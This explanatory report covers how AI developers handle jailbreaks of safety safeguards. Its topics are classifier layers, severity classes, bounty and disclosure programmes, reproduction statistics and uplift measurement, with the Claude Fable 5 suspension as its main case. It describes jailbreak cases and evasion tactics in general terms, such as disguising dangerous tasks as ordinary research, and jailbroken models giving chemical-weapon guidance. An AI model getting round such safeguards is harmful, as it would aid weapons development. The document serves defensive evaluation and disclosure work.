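# Using discovered vulnerabilities to fix AI safeguards and to decide whether to withhold a model

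## Safeguards, jailbreaks and capability thresholds

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can do useful work in biology, chemistry and computer security, but some of the same knowledge would help a person plan an attack. Developers therefore add safeguards, which are measures to keep a model from helping with serious harm. A jailbreak, which some companies and officials call a "bypass", is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Company staff, government institutes, academics and hobbyists keep finding new jailbreaks. For each one, the developer, and sometimes a government, must then decide whether to fix the weakness and carry on, restrict the model, or withhold it from the public.

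Much recent writing on the subject concerns one model, Claude Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released it on 9 June 2026 and suspended it three days later, after researchers at Amazon reported a jailbreak and the US government imposed export controls. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of Anthropic's trusted partners.

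### The layers of safeguards

Developers combine several safeguards. In a later post on Fable 5's defences against cyber misuse, Anthropic lists safety training, classifiers, access controls and offline monitoring.

In safety training, or refusal training, the developer trains the model on dangerous requests until it reliably declines them. Unusual wording can still get past this learned refusal. In 2026 the US Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of Congress, covertly asked four popular chatbots for attack plans. All four refused at first but produced a plan in under 12 hours, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock*. The investigators used consumer products, so the result is evidence against the products' safeguards as a whole rather than refusal training alone.

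A safety classifier is a separate, usually smaller AI system that reads requests or answers and blocks those it scores as dangerous. Some classifiers read the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), points out that with classifiers in place, a harmful request has to get past several machine-learning systems instead of one. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, a weaker model answers instead. Classifiers miss some harmful requests (false negatives) and block some harmless ones (false positives). Attackers can also deceive them deliberately, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) warns that capable attackers know how to make a dangerous task look like ordinary research.

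Access limits depend on who is asking, which no classifier can tell from the text of a request. A security professional hired to break into a company's network and a criminal breaking into the same network may send the model identical requests, though only the professional has authority to do the work. Anthropic blocks most work of this kind on Fable 5 until it can better restrict it to people it knows to be legitimate. The weak point of access limits is the identity check. When the June order barred foreign nationals from Fable 5, Anthropic could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. A verified customer can also turn malicious or have their account stolen.

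Monitoring after the fact means searching stored conversations for patterns of misuse. It can detect an attack spread over many innocent-looking requests, which a classifier that scores each request separately may miss. Anthropic requires customers to let it keep Fable 5 data for 30 days for this purpose, and its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* acknowledges that the policy has hurt its standing with customers. Monitoring finds misuse only after the user has the answer, so the developer can close the account and study the technique but cannot take the information back.

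Engineers call the combination "defence in depth". A jailbreak that gets past one layer may still be stopped by another. According to Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5*, a security researcher announced within days of Fable 5's launch that they had broken its controls, and Anthropic replied that the demonstration had not bypassed the classifiers.

### The safety margin and the three kinds of jailbreak

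Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four classes. "Prohibited" uses, such as ransomware or the sabotage of a water supply, help attackers far more than defenders. "High-risk dual use" covers the authorised break-ins described above. "Low-risk dual use" includes finding vulnerabilities that other models or tools can already find. "Benign" requests include debugging, installing patches and studying for a security certificate.

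There is no sharp boundary between the classes, but a classifier has to draw a line somewhere. If the developer draws it exactly where harm begins, small errors let harmful requests through. Anthropic therefore draws it before that point, so the classifier also blocks a band of probably harmless requests, called the safety margin. The company made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and at launch it blocked almost all biology requests. In Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, a journalist describes asking the model "What is protein?" the day after launch and being switched to a weaker one. In August Anthropic narrowed the margin, and in its own tests the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model fell by about 85%.

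Anthropic distinguishes three kinds of jailbreak by how far past this line they reach. Suppose a school runs a tutoring model that must not give away the answers to next week's exams. To be safe, the school also blocks general questions on the exam topics.

- **Minor jailbreak.** A pupil finds a wording that gets the model to explain photosynthesis. The school had blocked the topic only out of caution, and no answer has leaked. The jailbreak reached the safety margin and went no further.
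- **Narrow harmful jailbreak.** The wording produces the answer to question 7 of the biology paper, and fails on every other question. That is a real leak, but a small one.
- **Universal jailbreak.** One wording produces the answer to any question on any paper.

Anthropic classifies the Amazon finding as minor. The researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one instance, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then found that several weaker models could do the same. The company was judging its own product, and CNAS wrote in late June that the severity was still contested. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* also called the finding minor but acknowledged very limited knowledge of the specifics. As an example of a universal jailbreak, CNAS cites a text that users shared in ChatGPT's first months to unlock almost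 any forbidden subject.

Anthropic calls a jailbreak prompt universal if it unblocks an entire class of harmful behaviours, while CNAS uses the word for one that works on many different requests, possibly in unrelated fields. On 30 June Anthropic said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. Yet CNAS, citing Anthropic's documentation, reports that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government body that tests frontier models, built a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours. It says the institute extended the jailbreak to long autonomous tasks within days. Both statements can be true if the institute's technique covered too few tasks to count as universal. The strength of a "no universal jailbreak" claim therefore depends on how many kinds of task the testers tried, and for how long.

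### Why a jailbreak differs from a software bug

A programmer can fix a conventional software bug by finding and rewriting particular lines of code, and if the fix is sound, the old attack stops working. The industry has an established process for handling such vulnerabilities, with a public catalogue and a common scale for ranking them. techUK (2025), a British trade body, argues that this process will not carry over to AI because it was designed for static code.

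A model learns from training examples an approximate boundary between what to answer and what to refuse, so there is no faulty line of code to find. CNAS explains that better examples make the boundary more accurate, but no model generalises perfectly to requests that were not in its training data, and attackers look for the places where the boundary is wrong. Developers repair the boundary by training on more examples. For its August biology update, Anthropic says its staff rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, took comments from experts, produced new training data from the revised rules, retrained the classifier, and verified that it still generally caught harmful requests while letting more harmless ones through. Rewriting the rules alone took several weeks.

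The repair that followed the Amazon report shows what such a fix delivers. Anthropic says its retrained classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and also that it flags more harmless coding and debugging requests than before. So the developer gets a success rate where a programmer would hope for a closed hole, and ordinary users pay for part of it. (Software patches break things too, of course, though seldom as an accepted part of the design.)

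ChatGPT Agent is an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a user's behalf. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the counterpart of UK AISI, found two vulnerabilities in it, partly by exploiting traditional software flaws, and OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day. According to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, UK AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses when it tested the biological safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and OpenAI's remedies included product changes, policy enforcement and classifier training.

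The contrast between software vulnerabilities and jailbreaks can be overdrawn. Anthropic notes that no software is immune to vulnerabilities either, and that the difference lies in how easily people can find and patch them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, say that companies can usually implement a fix once they learn of a jailbreak. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and UK AISI have welcomed programmes that pay outsiders to report jailbreaks, modelled on software bug bounties. But the open questions they raise, listed in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, include how to mitigate a reported weakness, how to judge its severity, and what to do about attacks that work on several companies' models at once. Software's reporting channels seem to carry over to AI safeguards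 fairly well, but its methods of repair carry over much less.

Anthropic does not claim full robustness for Fable 5, and suspects that no provider can achieve it at present. Independent tests are consistent with this view. UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025) reports that UK AISI found every system it had tested vulnerable to some form of jailbreak, even though safeguards had improved. Gray Swan, a company that specialises in red-teaming (authorised attempts to defeat a system's safeguards), publishes newer figures in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. In November 2026 the tracker put the chance that a single attempt would break the chemical-weapons safeguards at 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, the figures were 2.9% and 6.2%. If attempts were independent, 50 of them at 1.4% would give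 an attacker about an even chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, and a developer that monitors its accounts may stop the attacker long before the fiftieth, which is a good argument for monitoring.

Developers can make jailbreaks more expensive to develop. Anthropic says it aims to make them either narrow or very expensive to produce, and to catch the rest by monitoring. The research organisation FAR.AI estimated these costs in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. Its testers ran the same attacks on four leading models in 2026 and found that the cost of breaking them varied more than a hundredfold. For Grok 4.5, the weakest, it cost $58 to develop an attack that worked in every field they tested. They found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that one, if it exists, would probably cost an attacker more than $14,000. That might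 deter a hobbyist but would hardly deter a state weapons programme, though the figure is a lower bound and the true cost could be far higher.

### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that a developer names in advance, promising to strengthen safeguards or withhold the model once it reaches that level. Developers have not settled what to measure that ability against. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, treats the choice of baseline (the tools and models an attacker already has) as an open question in its *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025).

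A safeguard flaw matters more in a model that has crossed a capability threshold because the safeguards are then blocking help that an attacker cannot easily get elsewhere. If a weak model's safeguards fail, the attacker gains roughly what a search engine or a free model would have supplied, so the uplift (the gain over the best tools otherwise available) is close to zero. By contrast, Anthropic's own assessments indicate that Fable 5 without safeguards could give significant uplift to someone developing a biological weapon. In Semafor's *Anthropic releases guardrailed version of Mythos for public use*, a spokesperson said that what separates Fable 5 from Mythos is "not what the model can do, but what our safeguards will allow". But a jailbreak of a very capable model may reach only its ordinary abilities, which is how Anthropic interprets the Amazon report. Someone therefore has to test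 each flaw to learn how serious it is, because the threshold indicates only how serious it could be.

### From a finding to a decision

CNAS wants the US government to set up a standing process for receiving jailbreak reports, reproducing each attack and its variants, testing it on other companies' models, assessing its severity and matching the response to that severity. For a developer, the work has six steps.

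1. **Reproduce.** Staff repeat the attack, vary it, and establish which layers it gets past.
2. **Measure.** They compare what the jailbroken model provides with what an attacker could get from the baseline.
3. **Rate.** They turn the measurements into a level of severity that outsiders can understand; the Frontier Model Forum issued a first common scale in November 2026, as Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports.
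4. **Fix.** They retrain or tighten the safeguards, then test the result against variants of the attack and against harmless requests.
5. **Decide.** With the residual risk in view (the risk that remains after the fix), the developer releases the model, restricts it, delays it or suspends it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) adds that firms must also weigh what the model does for defenders.
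6. **Restore.** If the developer has withheld or withdrawn access, it gives it back once the conditions for doing so are met.

Each step depends on the one before it, so skipping ahead has serious drawbacks. In the Fable 5 case, the suspension came first, when, according to Anthropic, the government had given it only verbal evidence. Reproducing and measuring the flaw took the next two weeks. Following the steps in order need not slow an emergency response, because for the most severe jailbreaks Anthropic proposes to deploy preliminary mitigations as soon as it has confirmed the severity, before a full repair is ready.

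The fifth step depends heavily on when the flaw is discovered. Before release, the developer controls the timetable and no customer relies on the model. The developer can impose a hold (keeping the model back until stated conditions are met), release the model to a few partners, or release it widely behind a very broad classifier. Anthropic chose a broad classifier for Fable 5's biology safeguards, and says that waiting for more precise safeguards would have delayed general access by weeks or months.

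After release, attackers may already be using the jailbreak, so every day without a fix carries risk. But suspending the model takes it away at once from all the customers who have built their work around it. The developer can retrain a classifier while the model stays available, require proof of identity for certain uses, or cut off access. Anthropic objected in June that a narrow potential jailbreak should not be cause for recalling a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people. It had an obvious commercial interest in saying so, but a recall does disrupt users' work, so the same flaw may justify withholding a model before release and only retraining a classifier afterwards. A developer can therefore benefit from testing late, which is a strong reason for outsiders to ask what it knew on the day of release.

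## Receiving a report and reproducing it

A developer cannot fix a jailbreak, or judge how serious it is, until its staff can reproduce it. Their ability to do so depends on who found the jailbreak, whether that person had a safe way to report it, and how much detail the report included.

### Where findings come from

A developer's internal red team can start before release and see classifier scores and logs that outsiders cannot. But its members share many of the designers' assumptions, so they tend to miss attacks that nobody at the company has thought of. Government institutes are less prone to this, and because they test several companies' models, they may notice a technique that works on all of them. However, they can examine only a few models in depth and depend on the access developers give them. Anthropic says that CAISI tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the repair that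 followed Amazon's report.

Bounty programmes pay outsiders for jailbreaks, which brings in far more people. Many of them run on HackerOne, a platform that connects companies with security researchers. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 participants in one challenge held more than 300,000 chats with a demonstration version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and four teams earned $55,000 between them. One team passed all eight levels with a universal jailbreak, one with a borderline-universal jailbreak, and two with a series of separate jailbreaks. With so few successes among so many attempts, a small internal team could easily have found none of these jailbreaks.

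Bounties usually pay hunters to attack a fixed set of questions, so hunters have little reason to report a leak on another subject or an attack that takes days of autonomous work. A bounty that nobody wins is also hard to interpret, because the number of hours spent testing doesn't show how skilled the testers were. Before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic said that outside testers had spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak (Insurance Journal, 2026), yet UK AISI needed only hours for its single-exchange jailbreak.

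Unpaid researchers choose their own targets, so they can find flaws outside the scope of every programme. Many of their reports never reach the developer. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that many researchers did not know which systems existed or which applied to their finding. Some post on social media instead. A public post may get the developer's attention quickly, but attackers can read it too, and it often contains little evidence.

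Account monitoring is the best source on what real attackers do, but it tends to miss careful ones, who spread their work over several accounts. One stated purpose of Anthropic's biology bounty is to test this monitoring, since staff can check whether it detected an attack they know took place.

### The terms of the main programmes

OpenAI opened its first biology bounty in July 2025. According to OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), the winner had to find one prompt that made ChatGPT Agent answer all ten of the company's biological and chemical safety questions from a new chat. The bounty tested universality, since a prompt that worked on only nine questions would not win the main prize.

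Later rounds changed the requirements. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025), which followed in September, also required that the prompt not trigger moderation. The next round, dated 23 April 2026 in VPN Central's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.5 Bio Bug Bounty to Test Universal Jailbreak Risks* (2026), covered GPT-5.5 only in the desktop version of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. A jailbreak that worked in ChatGPT but not in Codex would therefore have been out of scope. heise online's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program for biosafety* puts the number of questions in that round at five. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into a standing private programme for GPT-5.6 and later models.

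Anthropic also has a standing biology bounty. Under the *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), accepted participants receive a set of harmful biological questions and free access to a copy of the newest model with its current classifiers. On 30 June 2026, Anthropic announced a separate HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, along with a new team to monitor its main submission channels around the clock. Anthropic has published four classes of cyber request, which researchers can use to tell what counts as a finding.

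Most of these programmes require a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that binds the researcher to secrecy.

| Programme | Top reward | Who can take part | Secrecy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI biology, July and September 2025 | $25,000 for one prompt, $10,000 for a set of prompts | Invited researchers and accepted applicants | NDA on all prompts, answers, findings and communications | OpenAI |
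| OpenAI biology, April 2026 | $25,000 | Accepted applicants | NDA | heise online and Barton-Cooper and Gleave |
| OpenAI biology, from July 2026 | $50,000 | Accepted applicants | NDA | OpenAI |
| Anthropic biology, terms of March 2026 | $35,000 | Accepted applicants | NDA, which also covers jailbreaks that Anthropic has fixed | Anthropic |
| Anthropic cyber, from July 2026 | None | Anyone | No NDA; researchers agree the timing of publication with Anthropic | Barton-Cooper and Gleave |

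OpenAI's maximum reward for conventional security flaws is more than three times the biology reward, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. Finding a universal jailbreak of a leading model may also be expensive (FAR.AI's lower bound was $14,000), and in the 2025 rounds OpenAI offered the full prize only to the first person who succeeded. As Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out, Anthropic itself has warned that without well-paid legitimate channels, a malicious finder may sell the jailbreak on the black market.

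The secrecy terms also limit what outsiders can learn from a bounty. A participant who cleared all ten of OpenAI's questions could not announce it without the company's agreement, so the public depends on OpenAI to say whether anyone has won.

### Complaints about the channels

Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who have both broken the safeguards of leading models, argue that a researcher outside the bounty programmes has no safe way to report a jailbreak that helps with biological or chemical weapons. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any disclosure programmes they have. Google directs users to its products' feedback buttons, which have no place to describe an attack method. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper e-mailed xAI about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only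 an automated reply.

The complaint is somewhat too strong for Anthropic. In *Public Vulnerability Reporting*, the company has offered an open form for reporting universal jailbreaks on biological threats, and in May 2026 it was still inviting anyone to report jailbreaks by e-mail. But neither invitation comes with a clear promise of a reply. Anthropic's commitment to acknowledge reports within three business days is in a policy for technical flaws in its computer systems.

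Legal protection has a similar gap. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that probing a model for harmful answers breaks the developers' usage policies. Companies usually offer security researchers a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action over good-faith research. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) contains one but excludes adversarial testing of models, so a researcher who e-mails a jailbreak cannot be sure that the promise applies. An older version of OpenAI's bounty rules did extend safe harbour to research on model behaviour. Reporting anonymously would lower the researcher's risk, but Longpre and colleagues found that only three of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports.

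Researchers also have no reliable way to reach other developers whose models share the flaw. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI companies pass reports on to competitors. Anthropic asks anyone who finds a security flaw in several AI services to report it to each company separately, and promises never to restrict such reports. Participants in its biology bounty, however, may not discuss any jailbreak outside the programme without Anthropic's consent. The Frontier Model Forum has arranged an information-sharing agreement among its members, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave want those companies to publish how much they use it.

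Developers have reasons for these limits. If a researcher publishes a biological jailbreak before the developer has fixed it, anyone can use it, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that NDAs address this danger. Google has explained its limits on scope by saying that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that a few examples are sometimes enough to block a whole class of jailbreaks. OpenAI gives a reason related to Google's for its Safety Bug Bounty, a public programme that mainly covers flaws in AI agents. According to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*, jailbreaks are out of scope, and OpenAI says it wants to pay for bug fixes and cannot reward requests for general improvements. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns* dates the programme to March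 2026, and SecurityWeek gives its top reward as $7,500.

They also suspect a less public motive, fear of legal liability. Legal scholars have warned that a company may avoid keeping records of its models' risks because injured people could later use those records to prove negligence. That would give a developer a reason to leave a report unanswered, but nobody has shown that it explains any particular failure to respond.

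The danger of early publication justifies secrecy until a fix works, but it is a weaker argument for Anthropic's ban on discussing biology jailbreaks that it has already fixed. If a technique that no longer works on Claude still works on another company's model, discussing it openly could be dangerous, but that company's developers also urgently need to know about it, and the ban makes it harder to warn them.

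Longpre and colleagues have built a partial remedy, an open-source tool also called FLARE-AI. A researcher fills in one form and can send the report to several developers, government agencies and public databases at once. The team acknowledges that a central collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers, so by default the tool stores nothing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave go further and propose an independent clearing house that would grade each report, notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and let the researcher publish after a limited period.

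### What a usable report contains

Longpre and colleagues found that reporting forms range from 7 to 53 fields. Long forms speed up triage (the first sorting of reports by urgency) but discourage people from reporting.

- **The exact model version and settings.** Claude, for example, comes in several versions and modes, and people use it through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need the version, the access route and the user's location, yet most forms ask only for the model's name. The date and time matter too, because developers change classifiers without renaming the model.
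- **The full transcript.** Staff need every message from the start of the conversation, including any attached files and any standing instructions. An account name helps them find the original in their logs.
- **The number of tries.** The reporter should count the failures and say how many different wordings they tried.
- **The harm claimed.** The reporter should say which part of the answer is dangerous, and why they think it is correct.
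- **Who else knows.** Recipients told Longpre and colleagues that a reporter's plans to publish are critical for setting priorities. Among the forms surveyed, only those of Google and the CERT Coordination Center, a long-established clearing house for software flaws, ask about them.

A report should not spread the harm it describes. Anthropic asks people who find ordinary security flaws to exploit them only as far as needed to show that they exist. The same restraint is also appropriate for weapons information, and a reporter can usually redact the most dangerous passages until the developer provides a secure way to send them.

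### Repeating the attack

Staff should first look up the original conversation, if the developer still has it. The logs record which model answered, which classifiers ran and what they scored. Checking them takes minutes and can settle a dispute that would otherwise last weeks. If a report on Fable 5 arrives after the 30-day storage period, the conversation may already have been deleted.

Next they run the attack exactly as reported, with the same model version, settings and access route, using a clean chat for each try. They set the number of tries in advance, because stopping after a success, or continuing after a run of failures until one try succeeds, would distort the success rate. For each try they record which safeguards responded, such as the model refusing, a classifier blocking the answer, or a weaker model replying instead.

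Suppose the attack succeeds in 18 of 20 tries. The observed rate is 90%, but 20 tries is a small sample. A jailbreak whose true rate is 75% would still succeed 18 or more times in about 9% of such tests. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. One standard formula, the Wilson interval, works as follows, where p is the observed rate, n the number of tries, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

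- centre = (p + z²/2n) ÷ (1 + z²/n)
- margin = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

If the attack succeeds in 18 of 20 attempts (p = 0.9, n = 20), the interval has a centre of about 0.836 and a margin of about 0.137, so it runs from about 70% to 97%. This is enough to call the attack reliable, but not to distinguish it from one that succeeds 80% of the time.

OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty requires reported hijackings of AI agents to reproduce at least 50% of the time. By the same formula, 10 successes in 20 attempts give an interval from 30% to 70%, and a researcher needs 15 successes in 20 for the whole interval to lie above 50%. A threshold this high makes some sense for hijacking, where the attacker may get only one chance at each victim, but it would be a bad rule for jailbreaks, because an attacker can try again as often as the developer's monitoring allows.

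To test a claim that a technique is universal, staff have to apply it to many harmful tasks, ideally including some that the reporter never tried. Twenty tries of one prompt on one question don't show whether the technique works on other questions. Staff also vary the wording, since a technique that still works when reworded will be harder to block.

A single screenshot is weak evidence. The viewer cannot tell whether it shows the only attempt or the best of 500. It may leave out earlier messages that changed the answer's meaning, and images are easy to edit. The answer may also have come from the weaker model that responds to blocked Fable 5 requests, and cropping can hide the notice of the switch.

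The published evidence for the claim that Fable 5 had been jailbroken in its first days was a set of screenshots. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic examined the examples and concluded that some outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. Anthropic was defending its own product, and an outsider could not have verified either account from the screenshots. Others still repeated the claim as fact, for instance Schneier on Security in the headline *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026).

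A failed reproduction does not prove a report false. A jailbreak with a 5% success rate has about a 36% chance of failing 20 times in a row. By the Wilson formula, 20 failures in 20 tries are compatible with a true success rate of up to 16%, and lowering that limit to 1% takes nearly 400 straight failures. The developer may also have updated a classifier since the report, or staff may have missed a setting. The developer should ask the reporter to repeat the attack while staff watch the logs. If that fails too, staff should record the report as "not reproduced in 20 tries", so that a colleague can reopen it when a similar report arrives.

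### Judging the output

So far, "success" has meant only that the model answered. A jailbreak is dangerous only if the answer is also correct and harmful. A model that has stopped refusing may give a confident but wrong answer, or accurately repeat what is in a school textbook.

Developers can score outputs with an automated grader, a language model that compares each answer with a scoring guide and, if possible, an expert's reference answer. It can score thousands of outputs in an afternoon, but it may rate fluent, detailed answers as accurate when they are wrong, and text in the output can distort its scores. Experts are slow and expensive, but they are better at spotting a wrong quantity or missing step that would make a procedure fail. A sensible arrangement is to have the grader score everything and experts check a sample, including answers the grader marked as harmless.

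The experts' corrections can change the result substantially. If they find that six of the 18 "successes" contain errors that would make an attacker fail, the count falls to 12 in 20, a rate of 60% with an interval from 39% to 78%.

Whoever writes the scoring guide has considerable influence over the result. Anthropic pays its biology bounty on a sliding scale, using an internal guide to judge how detailed and accurate the answers are. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that researchers cannot see such guides, and that a company that promotes its safeguards has a motive to give low scores. They propose that developers publish the guide in enough detail for an outside expert to apply it, and allow appeals to an independent expert. This request seems modest, since publishing the criteria need not reveal the test questions.

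Correctness is usually easier to check in computer security than in biology. Staff can run the attack code against an isolated copy of the target software and see whether it works. In biology, carrying out the procedure could be dangerous and illegal, so experts mostly have to compare the answer with published research and their own laboratory experience. They may reasonably disagree, so the record should include how many experts read the answer and what they disagreed about.

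## Measuring what the flaw gives an attacker

Once staff know that a jailbreak works and that its answers are correct, they have to find out how much it would help someone cause harm. The measure is uplift, which is the difference between two probabilities:

uplift = the attacker's chance of success with the jailbroken model − the same attacker's chance with the best available alternative

The alternative to the jailbroken model can be a textbook, a hacking tool, a free model, or all of them together. If an attacker would succeed 10% of the time with the best of these and 15% with the jailbroken model, the uplift is five percentage points. Many researchers report the ratio instead, which here is 1.5. Ratios can mislead when the baseline is tiny, since a rise from 0.1% to 0.3% triples the chance of success but adds only 0.2 percentage points.

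Nobody can observe these probabilities for a real attack, so testers estimate them from tasks that resemble parts of one. The accuracy of each estimate depends on how well the tasks represent the attack.

### Why a forbidden answer is not evidence of uplift

Safeguards block requests by subject and apparent purpose, whether or not the attacker could find the answer elsewhere. Even hard-to-find information may concern a step that wasn't holding the attacker back.

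In a hypothetical attack with four independent steps, the attacker has a 90% chance of completing each of three steps and a 5% chance of completing the fourth. The overall chance of success is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.05, or about 3.6%. A jailbreak that makes one of the easy steps certain raises this to about 4%, while one that lifts the hard step from 5% to 20% raises it to nearly 15%. Transcripts of the two jailbreaks might look equally alarming. For this reason, Anthropic tests whether a model can help people through long tasks with many bottlenecks, and gives less attention to single answers.

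A jailbreak can give an attacker uplift even if every fact in the answer is public, because finding scattered facts, putting them in order and discarding the wrong ones takes time and skill. When biological defence specialists tested Claude Mythos 5 without its safeguards, they consistently praised its command of the published research and its ability to combine knowledge from different fields.

### Comparing models on cyber tasks

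Uplift is easiest to measure in computer security, where tasks are cheap to repeat. Testers can take copies of real programs, plant new flaws that no model has read about in training, and count how many each system finds. They run the same tasks on:

- the jailbroken model, using the jailbreak itself, since a version with its safeguards removed might perform better;
- weaker models that are already on the market;
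- open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's classifiers or monitoring;
- ordinary tools, such as scanners that look for known weaknesses and fuzzers that feed a program malformed input until it crashes.

Each system should get the same time, computing budget and care in prompting. If staff spend a week tuning the jailbroken model and an hour on the open-weight one, they will overstate the uplift.

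Suppose the jailbroken model finds 12 of 40 planted flaws, or 30%. If the best alternative finds 11, the uplift is 2.5 percentage points, so the attacker gains very little. If the best alternative finds 3, the uplift is 22.5 points, which is a large gain.

Forty flaws is a small sample, though. Newcombe's method, which combines the Wilson intervals of two rates, gives a 95% interval of about 5 to 39 points for the large gain, so the gain is probably real but its size is unclear. For the small gain, the interval is −17 to +22 points, so a developer would need to test far more than 40 flaws to claim that a jailbreak adds nothing.

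Staff should also check which flaws each system found. The jailbroken model's 12 flaws may be almost the same as the other 11, or they may include eight that nothing else could find. In the second case, an attacker who can run every tool would go from 11 flaws to 19, an uplift of 20 points that the totals don't show. Anthropic applies a similar idea to Fable 5, whose classifiers are supposed to block searches for vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot easily find.

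False alarms reduce the uplift a jailbroken model gives an attacker. If the model reports 400 suspected flaws and only 12 are real, someone with expertise has to sort them, and an attacker with that expertise needed less help to begin with. Finding a flaw is also only part of an attack. Staff should repeat the comparison on tasks such as writing code that exploits the flaw, because a jailbroken model may match the alternatives at finding flaws but be far better at exploiting them.

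### Measuring uplift in biology

Testers rely on expert grading, proxy tasks and human trials because they cannot ask people to build a biological weapon and count how many succeed.

In expert grading, specialists work with a model that has no safeguards and score how far it replaces scarce expertise. They can cover every stage of an attack in a few days, but the scores are subjective. In Anthropic's June 2026 tests of Mythos 5, the specialists who guided the model through attack scenarios also graded them, and judged them largely feasible.

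A proxy task needs similar skills to a dangerous task but is safer. In one, Anthropic gave six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, 16 hours to design a defence for rice against an engineered fungus. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams beat all the specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility, and Anthropic thinks this suggests that the model cancelled out the specialists' advantage. The evidence is thin, because generalists would take the top two places one time in five if six equally good teams were ranked at random. The graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI, but no team worked without the model to test that estimate.

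Human trials fill this gap with a control group that works without the model. Anthropic ran a small one in chemistry, with seven PhD chemists using Mythos 5 and three using only the internet. Anthropic reports significant uplift, but a control group of three is too small to show how large the uplift was.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial so far. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a harmless virus, used in gene therapy, from its genetic sequence. The models ran without safety classifiers, and the staff who assessed the samples did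 not know which group they came from.

The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with internet only (6.6%). The measured uplift was therefore −1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval (again by Newcombe's method) of about −10 to +7. The trial found no uplift on this outcome, but it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

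Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. After the trial, they pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to complete a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 procedural steps tracked. It did best at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without AI. On assembling DNA, the models often gave wrong sequences and reagents. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

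The trial cannot show what current models would do because its participants mostly used models that are well over a year old, such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, two hard parts of a real project.

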